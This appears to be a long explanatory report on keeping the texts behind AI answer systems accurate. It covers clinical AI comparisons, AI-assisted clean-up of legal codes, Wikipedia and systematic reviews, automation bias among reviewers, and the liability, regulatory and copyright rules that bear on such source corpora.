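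OpenEvidence's role in the second study is the strongest reason for caution. Palmer reports that the company approached the researchers three days after the NYU paper appeared. It supplied the questions, helped to plan the data collection, ran the survey and paid the raters. None of the researchers works for the company, and Feng analysed the ratings without knowing which system was which. The team also released the questions, answers and ratings so others can check them. These are good safeguards against a biased analysis, but they can't remove any bias from the company's questions or from which physicians chose to respond.

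### The companies' objections and the replies

OpenEvidence demanded that Nature Medicine retract the NYU paper and apologise. The company said on X that the researchers had asked for access to its system to build a competing product, and that the paper appeared after the company refused. Oermann replied that the team had disclosed its relevant interests under the journal's rules and stood by its results, according to *Generalist Versus Specialist*, a news article in the Journal of Medical Internet Research (Spichak, 2026). The team had submitted the paper in December 2025, six months before it came out.

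The company's other main objection was to two public tests in the same study, on which the general models also did better. The tests were samples of HealthBench and of MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Models can learn the answers to public tests in training, and the NYU team used general models to grade the HealthBench answers. Peter Bonis, chief medical officer at UpToDate's owner, told Palmer that such graders "tend to reward family resemblance".

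The journal's reviewers had raised the same problems before publication. In response, the team agreed to treat the physicians' ratings as its main evidence and added the 100 real questions. No model could have seen these in training, so they answer the objection about leaked questions well. The team also replaced its single AI grader with a panel of three, but Feng and colleagues found that such a panel's rankings barely correlated with physicians' rankings. Still, most AI graders agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence was best, so biased grading alone doesn't explain why the two studies disagree.

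In September, OpenEvidence released three new models for clinicians and announced that its Darwin model had scored 100% on MedQA, one of these tests (Bruce, 2026, *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*). The June studies therefore describe older versions of the product, and the MedQA score is weak evidence of how well the new models would answer doctors' own questions.

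The reviewers also objected that the NYU team had typed its questions into the clinical products' websites but reached the general models through programming interfaces. Hidden instructions or length limits on a website can change an answer. Vishwanath and colleagues replied that the clinical companies offered no other public access. UpToDate complained that the sample was small, that others couldn't reproduce it and that there was no reference standard for a correct answer. The criticism is fair, since the team published its scoring rules and some sample questions but kept the full set private.

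### A third comparison, focused on harm

*First, do NOHARM* (2025) describes a benchmark that measures how often AI advice could seriously hurt a patient. Its cases come from electronic consultations, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist for advice. According to *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), the benchmark has 1,100 tasks in ten specialties and 12,747 expert judgments of possible recommendations.

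The researchers first had to enter 100 cases by hand. After the NYU paper appeared, they published sample cases, scoring rules and code to reassure the companies, and four companies gave them direct access. In the July 2026 results, the products from OpenEvidence, Doximity, Amboss and Glass Health made severe errors in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, while the general models made them in 8.9% to 24.6%, as Palmer reports. UpToDate did not take part.

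All four clinical products made fewer severe errors than the best general model. This is better evidence for specialised products than a win by one company, because a lucky choice of questions is unlikely to have favoured four separate companies. The products probably share something that helps, which could be their medical sources or instructions that make them cover more of what a doctor needs to do.

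More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Model-side support checks can't detect these because they examine only the sentences in an answer. A checker would also need a list of what a good answer must contain, such as the actions a guideline requires for the condition. Editors could help by setting out these actions in a clearly marked list, though the system would still have to retrieve the list and use all of it.

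### Why none of these studies isolates editing

Neither of the June studies shows whether expert editing made answers better or worse. OpenEvidence and UpToDate differ from the general models in their underlying model, search method, instructions and interface, as well as in their sources. The general models could also search the web, where they could find many guidelines that experts maintain, so both sides used edited texts.

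In an example from Feng and colleagues, two systems answered a question about yearly blood tests after weight-loss surgery, and both relied on guidance from the same American surgical society. One said the society recommends tests every three months in the first year and every six months in the second. The other said it recommends tests every three to six months in the first year and annually after that. The systems may have found different editions of the guidance, or one may have misread the text. Rating the two answers can't show whether an error came from the source or from how a system read it.

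New features make it even harder to tell whether a product improved because of the people who maintain its sources. Doximity's PeerCheck has specialists review some of the AI's answers, and OpenEvidence's EvidenceGrade uses a model to grade the strength of the evidence behind an answer. Any improvement may come from these checks, which take place after the model has written its answer.

A publisher could isolate the effect of editing by testing its product with two versions of its own collection. One would be the current version. In the other, the publisher would undo a year of editing by restoring old pages, removing new status marks and reversing corrections. Everything else would stay the same, including the model, the search settings, the instructions and any later checks. If $E$ is the share of answers with a serious error, the benefit of that year's editing for a model $M$ is

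$$\Delta(M) = E(M, \text{old texts}) - E(M, \text{current texts})$$

The publisher should run the test with an older and a newer model, each with and without web search. If $\Delta$ fell almost to zero for the newer model with web search, the model would be making up for the missing year of editing. If $\Delta$ stayed large, better models would not have replaced the editors' work. Even a $\Delta$ near zero would not show that editing is unnecessary, because the model might be using text maintained by another publisher's editors.

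The result would depend heavily on the choice of questions. Suppose that 10% of clinicians' questions concern advice that changed during the year, and that the old text causes a serious error in 40% of those answers. The old collection would produce only about four extra errors in a random sample of 100 questions, which would be easy to miss, but about 40 in a sample of 100 questions about changed advice. Specialists would compare each answer with the current guidance and record wrong statements, omissions and refusals separately, so that a more cautious product wouldn't simply look worse.

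Only the publishers can run this test, because outsiders can't restore the old pages. But researchers with a subscription could run a simpler one by choosing recommendations due for revision, asking a product about them every week, and noting when the publisher's page changes and when the AI's answer does. The time from the new guidance to the revised page would measure the editors' delay, and any further time before the AI answers correctly would measure the delay in the rest of the system.

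## Trials of AI as an assistant to editors

Much of an editor's delay comes from finding the texts that need attention. When the limit for veldoran changes, somebody has to find every page, table and handbook that repeats the old one. A model can read the whole corpus in advance and let people decide what to do about each text. Correcting a fault in the text fixes it for all later users, unlike a check at answer time. Researchers have tried this division of labour on legal codes, Wikipedia and systematic reviews of medical research.

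### How STARA reads a legal code

*What Is the Law?*, by Surani, Gailmard and colleagues, introduces the Statutory Research Assistant (STARA), a system from Stanford University's RegLab that looks for every provision of a given kind in a legal code. Ordinary legal search tools return a handful of the best matches, which doesn't help anyone who needs a complete list. The paper gives the example of the US Justice Department, which set out to count the federal crimes in 1982 and after two years could only guess that there were about 3,000.

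Statutes are hard to search in pieces because many provisions are only fragments of sentences. One item in the United States Code consists of the words "Any efficiencies or cost savings achieved" and some detail about moving agencies to "the Corporation". A conventional RAG system added the paragraphs before and after the item, but these don't define the Corporation or include the start of the sentence.

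STARA's software first splits the code into its smallest numbered units and records where each one sits in the hierarchy, which in one section of immigration law is eight levels deep. It then combines short units and divides long ones into chunks of about 1,000 words. The team had found that the model often lacked context with fewer than 100 words and became unreliable with more than 2,000. Each chunk receives up to four additions:

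- Headings: the titles of the chapter, section and other divisions above it.
- Definitions: the meaning of any term that the code defines elsewhere, including in distant sections.
- Lead-ins: the opening words of a sentence that continues in a numbered list.
- Suffixes: later text that limits or changes what the chunk means.

These additions show the model that the Corporation is the US International Development Finance Corporation and that the item belongs to a reorganisation plan the President had to send to Congress. STARA also tracks which provisions each definition covers. For example, Chapter 41 of San Francisco's Administrative Code defines terms for that chapter only, so STARA attaches those definitions to the chapter's provisions.

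To start a search, a user describes what counts as a match and can add examples. A model turns the description into detailed criteria, and a broad keyword filter picks out several thousand candidates. (Users can also skip the filter and run the model on the whole code.) Llama 3.3 70B, an old open model, then judges each candidate separately, gives reasons and extracts details such as the penalty for a crime.

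### What the search found and what it cost

Surani and colleagues compared STARA's results with three lists that people had compiled. Recall is the share of the listed provisions that STARA found, and precision is the share of its results that were correct.

| Search | On the human list | Recall | New results | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal crimes | 1,469 | 99.8% | 514 | 98% |
| Reports that agencies owe Congress | 1,449 | 99.5% | 5,365 | 96% |
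| San Francisco commissions | 111 | 100% | 33 | 94% |

All three lists were incomplete, which makes the recall figures less conclusive. The compilers of the list of crimes had searched for set phrases, and STARA also uses a keyword filter, so a crime in unusual wording could be missing from both the list and STARA's results. The team estimated precision by checking 50 results per search by hand. For commissions, 47 of the 50 were correct, so the true share of false alarms could be between about 1% and 17%.

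The team also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. With only the raw text and basic instructions, the model found 99% of the known crimes, but only 58% of its results were crimes. Better instructions raised this precision to 76%, adding lead-ins and suffixes raised it to 96%, and the remaining additions raised it to 98%. The code's structure therefore mainly reduced false alarms, leaving people less to read. A search that finds 1,943 real crimes would also produce about 1,400 false ones at 58% precision, but only about 40 at 98%.

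STARA was worse at describing the crimes than at finding them. It gave a complete and correct account of the offence, its severity and its penalty for only 76% of a sample of 50 provisions. Lawyers can use such a list as an index, but they still have to read the provisions and remove duplicates, which STARA doesn't merge. Surani and colleagues first reported 2,305 criminal provisions and later corrected the number to 1,983 because they had counted some sections more than once.

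General research tools did far worse on the same task. The best of them, Google's Gemini Deep Research, found 282 provisions, about a seventh as many as STARA. A Westlaw tool for surveying laws cited 121 provisions that don't exist. These products date from early 2025, and today's agents would probably do much better.

Surani and colleagues report that STARA's commission search took 20 minutes and cost $0.86, and they estimate that a person would take 8 to 13.5 hours and cost about $3,000. They extrapolated the human figures from two city employees, who searched for about two hours and found 21 and 30 of the 35 known bodies in the Administrative Code. The team assumed that the employees would continue at the same pace. The $0.86 covers only computer rental, not the lawyers' time for defining a "commission" and checking the results. If a lawyer spent five minutes on each of 144 results, the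 checking alone would take 12 hours, about as long as the estimated manual search. The more important advantage is probably completeness, since the two employees missed 40% and 14% of the known bodies.

### Why earlier clean-ups failed

Searching is only one obstacle to cleaning up a legal code. *Code Rot* (Ho, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses its title as the term for the buildup of provisions that are obsolete, unenforceable or too tangled to follow. The paper argues that legislators get credit for passing new laws but little for maintaining old ones, and that no institution has the job of finding obsolete provisions systematically. In 2014, for example, Congress abolished 48 reports that agencies had to write and created 70 new ones.

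The bodies that revise state laws are often short of money and authority. New York's commission has had no state funding since 2016, and only half of such commissions are allowed to recommend removing a law. Legislators who want to clean up the law often can't tell whether a change would alter its meaning, because they don't know which other provisions depend on the text they would be changing.

One of the paper's examples suggests that better searching won't always help. The Federal Reserve must report every year on a programme of presidential $1 coins. The Treasury stopped minting the coins for circulation in 2011, and the programme ended by 2016. Since 2012, the Federal Reserve has recommended abolishing the report, so Congress could have learned that it is useless, but the requirement is still in force.

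Earlier AI projects also achieved less than their publicity suggested. Ohio credited a Deloitte tool called RegExplorer with helping it remove 2.2 million words from its regulations. But of the about 930 rules the state rescinded, 517 governed instant lottery games it no longer ran and 179 were duplicate rules on horse racing. The Lottery Commission presumably knew which games had ended and could have found those rules without AI. In Virginia, agency staff had reviewed regulations by hand for three years and had essentially reached the governor's target before an AI pilot began. Ho and colleagues helped build STARA, so they have an interest in criticising other tools, but Ohio's own annual reports support their point about the lottery rules.

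### From 528 reports to an ordinance

San Francisco's codes and resolutions contain nearly 16 million words. The City Attorney's office first worked with RegLab on a list of the city's commissions, which the city needed for a review that voters had ordered. The office then looked for every passage that requires a city department to write a report. According to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney introduces legislation to modernize municipal code with technology* (2025), the number of these requirements had grown from roughly 177 in 2000 to 528. Reporting requirements were a good place to start because the city can usually delete one without rewriting the law around it.

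| Step | Who did it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Find every required report | STARA, using a definition agreed with the lawyers | 528 reports |
| Exclude those an ordinance couldn't change, or that were already gone or under revision | The City Attorney's office | 488 left |
| Judge which ones still served a purpose | City departments, with the lawyers | 140 to delete, 34 to change |
| Decide | The Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature | Passed with some reports restored |

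STARA's task was to determine whether a passage required a report, not whether the report was worth writing, which often depended on facts that weren't in the code. City lawyers contacted every department responsible for a report and learned that staff had not filed some reports for years. Some departments had not known they owed a report. Others explained that a seemingly obsolete requirement still helped with oversight. The proposed deletions included a report every two years on a type of newspaper rack, although the city had already removed them all.

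None of the three published accuracy tests covered this search. The lawyers' review would have caught false alarms but not reports that STARA had missed. Missing a report does little harm here, because the report stays in the code. A hospital searching for pages that still give the 40 mg limit would need to be much more certain that it had found them all.

Departments proposed which of their own reports to cut, and the lawyers said that every department was enthusiastic. The people who write a report often know best whether it is useless, but it is also meant to hold them to account. The Planning Department found that it was failing to produce about half of its recurring reports and knew of no complaints. Its housing report of April 2023 had overstated evictions by 1,600, or roughly 40%, and nobody had noticed. This is good evidence that nobody read that report closely, though it may still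 have been worth reading closely.

*Cleaning Up Policy Sludge* (Surani, Gailmard and colleagues, 2025) reports that City Attorney David Chiu described the work as "likely a project we would never have undertaken" without STARA. The draft took about two months, and the supervisors took another 13 months to pass it.

### A bill too long to follow

An ordinance to rewrite San Francisco's city code grew from 351 pages when the City Attorney introduced it to 362 by the time of the vote. In June 2026, Angela Calvillo, the clerk of the Board of Supervisors, pointed out that the official summary left out some of the changes. According to *San Francisco supervisors balk at 362-page city code rewrite* (Waldron, 2026), she and a member of her staff also had trouble working out what parts of the text would do. Supervisor Myrna Melgar told her colleagues that she had run the ordinance through Claude.

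The board postponed the vote for two weeks, during which supervisors restored several reports, including one on sexual harassment, and a requirement for the police and the district attorney to share data on domestic violence. The ordinance passed on 14 July by seven votes to four. The local news site Mission Local (2026) reports that it also changed the audit of the city's surveillance technology from every year to every five years. Supervisor Jackie Fielder objected that frequent audits protect civil liberties. The audit still had a purpose because the city still uses the technology, so making it less frequent was a policy decision in a bill that supporters had presented largely as a clean-up.

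Ho and colleagues state that the final ordinance deletes or consolidates 174 reports, but that is the number in the original proposal, so the true figure is probably lower. They defend the single large bill by arguing that lawyers and departments had examined each change separately, and that smaller bills don't keep pace. A 2023 ordinance meant to reduce reporting had removed two reports and added one. Their point about speed is fair, but the supervisors restored reports that had passed the earlier examination, which suggests that a second group of reviewers with different interests was useful.

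For Congress, the paper proposes independent commissions that would put together similar packages for a vote without amendments. In San Francisco, supervisors used amendments to save the reports they wanted to keep. The proposal would limit the packages to provisions that no longer work as intended, but someone would still have to decide which provisions qualify. An easier improvement would be a table like the one the House of Representatives' law revision office publishes with its codification bills. It could list each change with the old wording, the reason and the department that asked for it, and separate obsolete provisions from policy choices.

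The list of commissions has had less effect so far. A task force recommended abolishing or merging about 40% of the city's 152 boards and commissions (Local News Matters, 2026). By March, supervisors seemed unlikely to adopt many of its recommendations (Maripuu, 2026, *SF supervisors seem unlikely to adopt many commission streamlining recommendations*).

### Finding contradictions across Wikipedia

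STARA looks at provisions one at a time, but a contradiction involves at least two passages, and even a modest corpus has millions of possible pairs. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) describes CLAIRE, a system that avoids comparing every pair by taking one short factual statement at a time and searching the rest of Wikipedia for evidence against it. The number of searches therefore grows with the number of statements, but CLAIRE will miss a contradiction if its search doesn't find the other passage.

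After each search, the model uses what it has found to decide what to look for next. It can also request help telling apart people with the same name, or an explanation of a technical term. It then scores the statement from 0 to 1 for how likely another passage is to contradict it. In one example, an article gives 1515 as the year a French nobleman received a title, but a table elsewhere gives 1492, the year he was born.

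To estimate how common contradictions are, the team ran CLAIRE on 700 randomly chosen statements from English Wikipedia. It flagged 44, and people confirmed that 23 of them (3.3% of the sample) conflicted with another passage. The 99% confidence interval for the rate is 1.6% to 5.0%. The estimate is a minimum because nobody knows how many contradictions CLAIRE missed.

Nearly half of the flags were false alarms. CLAIRE mixed up people with the same name and treated rounded numbers or translated titles as contradictions. It also compared statements about different years, a mistake that would be common in a hospital store where some pages describe past practice. At the same rates, a store of 100,000 statements would give editors about 6,300 flags to examine, of which some 3,000 would be false.

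The team also built a harder test of 955 statements, about a third of them contradicted by another passage. CLAIRE, running on GPT-4o, classified 69% of the test statements correctly, while always answering "consistent" would have scored 59%. When the team compared a contradicted statement with a consistent one, CLAIRE gave the contradicted one the higher score about 75% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. These results may overstate CLAIRE's accuracy, because the people who labelled the statements worked from passages that CLAIRE had found and would probably have missed any contradiction it missed. Newer models may do better, but they would still have to find the right passages.

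More than half of the contradictions in this test concerned numbers, and in many of these the numbers differed by just one, often in a date. A one-year error in the history of a dukedom rarely matters, but editors of medical texts can't dismiss small numerical differences so easily.

Eight experienced Wikipedia editors tried CLAIRE as a browser extension. Each spent 30 minutes looking for contradictions in one article with the extension, and 30 minutes on another with any other tools they liked, including search engines and chatbots. They found 64.7% more contradictions per hour with CLAIRE. The comparison with other tools makes this result more convincing, though eight people is a small group. The team also chose articles it knew contained several contradictions, so editors would gain less on ordinary pages.

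A contradiction also doesn't show which passage is wrong, so if CLAIRE found two contradictory pages on veldoran, a pharmacist would still have to check the committee's decision.

### Screening and extraction in systematic reviews

Model-assisted reading could shorten the long wait between a new trial and a new recommendation in systematic reviews. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested otto-SR, a system that screens studies and extracts their data. It recognised 96.7% of the eligible studies, compared with 81.7% for the usual method of two human reviewers. It rejected 97.9% of the ineligible ones, compared with 98.1% for the humans.

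At these rates, if a search for veldoran trials returned 5,000 records, 40 of them eligible, otto-SR would miss about one eligible record and the human reviewers about seven. Each method would also let through around 100 ineligible records, so finding more trials with otto-SR would require almost no extra reading.

Otto-SR extracted data correctly 93.1% of the time, compared with 79.7% for the human reviewers. At otto-SR's rate, a review that relies on 50 extracted numbers would still contain three or four errors on average. An expert could concentrate on checking the few numbers that determine the recommendation, such as the count of falls at each dose.

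Cao and colleagues then used otto-SR to repeat and update 12 Cochrane reviews in two days, which they estimate would normally take about 12 person-years. For a typical review, the system wrongly excluded no studies and found two eligible ones that the original reviewers had probably missed. In two reviews a result became statistically significant, and in one a result stopped being significant. The updates included newer research, so these changes don't show that the original conclusions were wrong. A guideline's panel would still have to decide what to recommend.

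### Reviewers who approve without checking

All of these arrangements assume that people examine the model's output. The people checking the Wikipedia sample evidently did, since they rejected 21 of CLAIRE's 44 flags. An editor who accepted every flag would have altered up to 21 sound statements to resolve 23 real contradictions. But they were doing research, and an editor working through 6,300 flags to a deadline may be less careful.

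The danger that experts will accept wrong advice from AI is easier to measure in medicine, where researchers can deliberately give them wrong advice. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only about 20% of the time when it was wrong. The accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to about 45%, so expertise helped but did not fully protect them. Editors usually have more time and can look up the original source, so they may do better.

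Seven of the eight Wikipedia editors said that CLAIRE made them more confident in identifying contradictions, but a tool that gave persuasive wrong explanations could have the same effect, so greater confidence does not show that reviewers are checking well. When Semnani and colleagues had people label statements for their test, the interface showed arguments both for and against a contradiction. This seems a sensible safeguard because the reviewer has to choose between two explanations rather than simply agree with one, but the team did not measure whether it reduced mistaken approvals.

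A hospital could measure for itself how much protection the editor's review provides. It would mix some deliberately wrong suggestions into the editor's queue, such as a proposal to withdraw the current veldoran page and keep the old one, and record the share that the editor approves. Software would have to block these test changes from reaching the live store. The hospital should also hide some known faults among the pages that the model did not flag, because an editor who looks only at flagged pages will never find faults in the others.

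## Rules on who answers for source texts and who may use them

A patient can be harmed if an editor approves an incorrect page or if a model misinterprets a correct one. A Canadian dispute over plane tickets shows who may have to pay when the page is correct.

### A correct page and a wrong answer

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt looked for flights on Air Canada's website. Its chatbot told him that he could travel at the normal price and apply for the airline's reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to the airline's page on bereavement travel, which ruled out applications made after the trip. Moffatt applied for the reduced fare after he flew and did not receive it.

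In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which hears small claims, ordered the airline to pay Moffatt CA$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told customers. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the company was responsible for everything on the site, including the chatbot's replies. The airline also said Moffatt could have followed the link in the chatbot's reply. Rivers answered that a customer has no reason to know that one part of a website is more accurate than another.

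The bereavement page was correct, current and one click away, so editing it further would not have helped Moffatt, though a check that compared the chatbot's answer with the linked page might have. A company therefore can't rely on good source text as a defence.

However, Air Canada gave the tribunal no evidence about how the chatbot worked. Moffatt used it a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot may have picked from prewritten replies. If so, the wrong answer was itself a source text that contradicted the page, and an editor could have found the fault by comparing the two. The decision also doesn't bind other courts. It settles only what the company owes its customer and leaves the company to decide who on its staff should have caught the mistake.

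### What the EU's AI Act requires of a corpus

The European Union's AI Act has an article on data quality, written mainly with training in mind. The European Commission's *Article 10*, an online edition of the article as amended in July 2026, covers the training, validation and testing data of "high-risk" AI systems. These data must be relevant to the system's purpose, representative enough for it, and as complete and error-free as the developer can reasonably make them. Developers must also have procedures for matters such as the data's origin, labelling, cleaning and updating.

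Whether this applies to a page that a system looks up after its launch depends on the definitions in the European Commission's *Article 3*. The table applies those definitions to a veldoran page.

| Kind of data | Purpose | When a veldoran page would probably count | Required quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and validation | Adjusting the model and its settings | The developer trains the model on the hospital's pages | Article 10's full list |
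| Testing | Confirming performance before launch | The developer tests the assistant on a copy of the store | Article 10's full list |
| Input | Producing an output | The assistant retrieves the page to answer the nurse | Relevant and sufficiently representative |

The last row comes from the European Commission's *Article 26*, which sets out the duties of deployers, the organisations that use a system. They must ensure the quality of input data only as far as they control it, and a hospital controls its own document store. But this duty doesn't mention errors or updating. The old 40 mg page is plainly about the right drug, though a regulator could argue that a lapsed limit is not "relevant" to a system meant to give current advice. The Act doesn't make that explicit.

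The Commission's summary of Article 10 is broader than the law, and the Commission warns that its summaries aren't binding. In the summary, the requirements apply to all datasets in high-risk systems, even where no training is involved, but the legal text applies them in that case only to testing data. Standard Intelligence's *Embedding knowledge base governance* treats the legal status of a RAG corpus as an open question and recommends following Article 10 anyway. The company sells compliance help, but its advice is reasonable because a wrong page does the same damage whether or not Article 10 covers it. Article 15 also requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate throughout their life, and a neglected corpus could indirectly put a system in breach of that requirement.

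None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed fields such as recruitment and education, and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products such as medical devices. A system on the market by then is covered only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Replacing a page in the store probably does not change the design. A private hospital could therefore launch an assistant in 2027 and keep changing its texts without these duties ever applying.

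The same regulation narrows the term "safety function". According to its preamble, an AI system has one only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, and a system that merely assists users does not. Engineers following the IEC's approach would start from the hazard instead. EU law might treat an assistant that answers from a maintenance manual as merely assisting users, even though a mechanic who follows an outdated page could lose a hand.

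Article 26 comes close to describing an editor's authority. Deployers must assign oversight of the system to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If deployers have reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk, they must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. They must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that the Act's logging duties presuppose a record of which passages the system retrieved and from which documents. That reading seems sensible, but Article 26 doesn't mention passages. Six months is also short, because a hospital could delete its October logs in April before anyone has noticed a fault.

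### How the FDA treats the sources behind a recommendation

In the United States, the quality of the sources helps determine whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates a clinical tool at all. Under a 2016 law, software that advises clinicians is not a medical device if it meets four criteria:

- It doesn't process medical images or signals, such as the trace from a heart monitor.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as patients' records and clinical guidelines.
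- It supports a health professional's decision without replacing their judgment.
- It lets the professional review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets these criteria. The agency expects information to come from "well-understood and accepted sources", which include peer-reviewed papers, clinical guidelines, textbooks and reference material from accredited medical institutions. It regards software as a device if the software proposes a specific diagnosis from information that can't be traced to such sources. It expects medical information other than published studies and guidelines to have been independently verified as accurate, reliable, supported by evidence and not missing anything important. A hospital's own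 dosing page would probably have to meet that description.

The FDA's most direct advice on upkeep is in a footnote to an example about prescription drugs. Developers should keep the information up to date, display its source prominently and give users a way to reach the current version, such as a link to DailyMed, a government website of drug labels. Elsewhere the FDA recommends identifying guidelines by date or version. These recommendations are closer to an editor's work than anything in the EU's Article 26, but they aren't binding. The FDA also sets no deadline for updates and doesn't ask for a responsible person.

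The fourth criterion protects users better against model errors than against source errors. A nurse who opens the veldoran page can see if the assistant misquoted it, but if the page is the old one, she finds 40 mg there too. A date helps only if she knows or suspects that a newer page exists, so the link in the footnote matters more than its position suggests. The FDA also recognises that people tend to rely too much on automated suggestions, especially under time pressure, so it does not accept that software for critical, urgent decisions meets the criterion.

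The guidance is unclear for fast-moving fields. The law firm Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support CDS software guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA does not address tools built on novel data sources or emerging evidence. A living guideline should qualify because it is still a guideline. A tool that reads last week's trials directly is less certain to qualify, so a cautious developer might prefer established texts even when they lag behind the evidence.

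### The UK's trial of a guideline assistant

Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has used its AI Airlock programme to test how such a tool might satisfy a regulator. The programme is a "sandbox", in which companies try out products under the regulator's supervision before seeking approval. One of the four case studies in MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Programme Report* was SmartGuideline, made by the company AutoMedica, which answers clinicians' questions from NICE guidance and parts of the British National Formulary (BNF), the standard British reference work on drugs. The case study tested whether careful retrieval from curated sources could reduce invented answers enough to address the regulator's concerns.

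In February 2025, doctors asked either SmartGuideline or ChatGPT-4o questions based on NICE guidance or the BNF, without knowing which system they were using. People then evaluated every answer.

| Version tested | System | Answers | Hallucinations | No usable response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early prototype | SmartGuideline | 413 | 0 | 35 (8.5%) |
| Early prototype | ChatGPT-4o | 80 | 6 (7.5%) | 0 |
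| Later version | SmartGuideline | 436 | 0 | 5 (1.1%) |
| Later version | ChatGPT-4o | 436 | 23 (5.3%) | 3 (0.7%) |

The prototype often failed to respond because its safety rules were strict and it had only NICE guidelines, while many questions were about drugs. Adding BNF data improved it considerably. Selecting texts is an editor's task, and here missing texts were a bigger problem than bad ones. Wording still mattered in the later version, which could list signs that a patient with a venous leg ulcer needs referral but gave no response to a question about "referral criteria" for the same condition.

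Zero hallucinations in 436 answers is a strong result, but a system with a true hallucination rate of 0.7% would also produce none in about one in twenty such trials. SmartGuideline and ChatGPT-4o used different search methods, rules and source texts, so we can't tell from the trial how much the curated texts contributed. ChatGPT-4o is also an old model now.

Under the MHRA's scoring, SmartGuideline had a low clinical risk of 2, compared with 9 for ChatGPT-4o. A missing response counted as no clinical risk because it gives a doctor nothing wrong to act on. That is fair when the doctor can look elsewhere. But only failures to respond counted as omissions, so an answer that left out one essential step might not have counted at all. Most of the unsafe answers in the NICE study by Lewis and colleagues left out an essential step.

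The trial was not designed to find source errors. Its questions came from the same guidance as the answers, so an answer that repeated a wrong guideline would have looked correct. Of the 19 trainee family doctors who tried the tool, 28% saw a potential for bias in the answers. Their discussion focused more on guidelines that they felt did not always represent diverse populations than on the model. Other clinicians said the tool would need local hospital guidance to be truly useful. Adding that guidance would bring in texts that NICE's editors don't maintain.

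The MHRA concluded that tests of this kind could inform future guidance and that developers should weigh gains in safety against the loss of some answers. It published the report in October 2025 and states that the report is not formal guidance, so the trial created no new duty to maintain a corpus, although it did produce a useful method of testing.

### Copyright in the editors' work

AutoMedica needed test licences from NICE and from the publisher of the BNF before it could build anything. Permission is harder to get when the developer competes with the publisher. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, wanted to build an AI search engine for American case law. The judgments were free to use, but Ross also wanted Westlaw's editorial material. According to the trial judge's 2025 ruling, Thomson Reuters refused a licence because Ross was a competitor.

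Ross instead bought about 25,000 training memos from a contractor. Each had a legal question and several passages from judgments, labelled from "great" to "irrelevant". The memo writers based many questions on Westlaw's headnotes, in which its editors summarise a point of law from a case. The "great" passages were most often those the editors had linked to the headnote. So Ross's system was learning from the editors' decisions about which passage supports which point, even though its users saw only text from the judgments.

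On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld a finding that Ross infringed copyright in 2,243 of Thomson Reuters' headnotes. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, wrote that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross's copying was not fair use, the American exception that permits some unlicensed copying. Ross had used them for a very similar purpose, to build a direct competitor. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes the ruling as the first US appellate decision on whether AI training can be fair use.

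Headnotes are a borderline case for originality. Westlaw's editors try to keep them within 800 characters and generally follow the court's language. Under the merger doctrine, copyright doesn't protect wording when an idea can be expressed in very few ways. Authors Alliance, a group that supports wide access to knowledge, argues in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court got this doctrine wrong and harmed fair use. At the June hearing, Ross's lawyer relied on the same court's April decision in *ASTM v. UpCodes*, a dispute over the online publication of technical standards that governments had adopted as law (Third Circuit transcript, 2026). The judges were not persuaded that that decision settled the case in Ross's favor.

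The decision concerns a system that wasn't generative, and it doesn't directly address a RAG system that retrieves and quotes a publisher's text. Copyright doesn't cover facts, so any developer may state that veldoran's limit is 20 mg or that a court has overruled a case. Copying thousands of a publisher's explanations into a corpus without a licence is much riskier.

This has both benefits and risks for safety. Copyright income helps to pay the editors, and a publisher that couldn't protect their work might employ fewer of them. But developers who can't get a licence may use free texts that nobody keeps current. Publishers could reduce the harm by charging for explanations while giving away status marks and dates. A developer who knew only that a page had lapsed could at least stop using it. Legislation.gov.uk already publishes its list of unapplied amendments as data. Licences should also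 require customers to remove withdrawn pages.

### Should a named editor be able to withdraw a text?

None of these rules requires an organisation to name someone who can withdraw a dangerous page from an AI system. The main argument for naming someone is speed. *Moffatt* makes the company liable, and the EU's rules will let a system's overseers suspend the whole system, but a hospital won't readily switch off answers about every drug because one page is wrong. Someone who can withdraw only that page has less reason to hesitate. Publishing that person's name also gives a nurse who notices the fault someone to tell.

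Withdrawing the only veldoran page also carries a risk, because the model may then answer from training and still give 40 mg. The editor should therefore leave a short notice in its place, stating that the old limit no longer applies and where to find the new one. The system should decline to give a dose without a current page.

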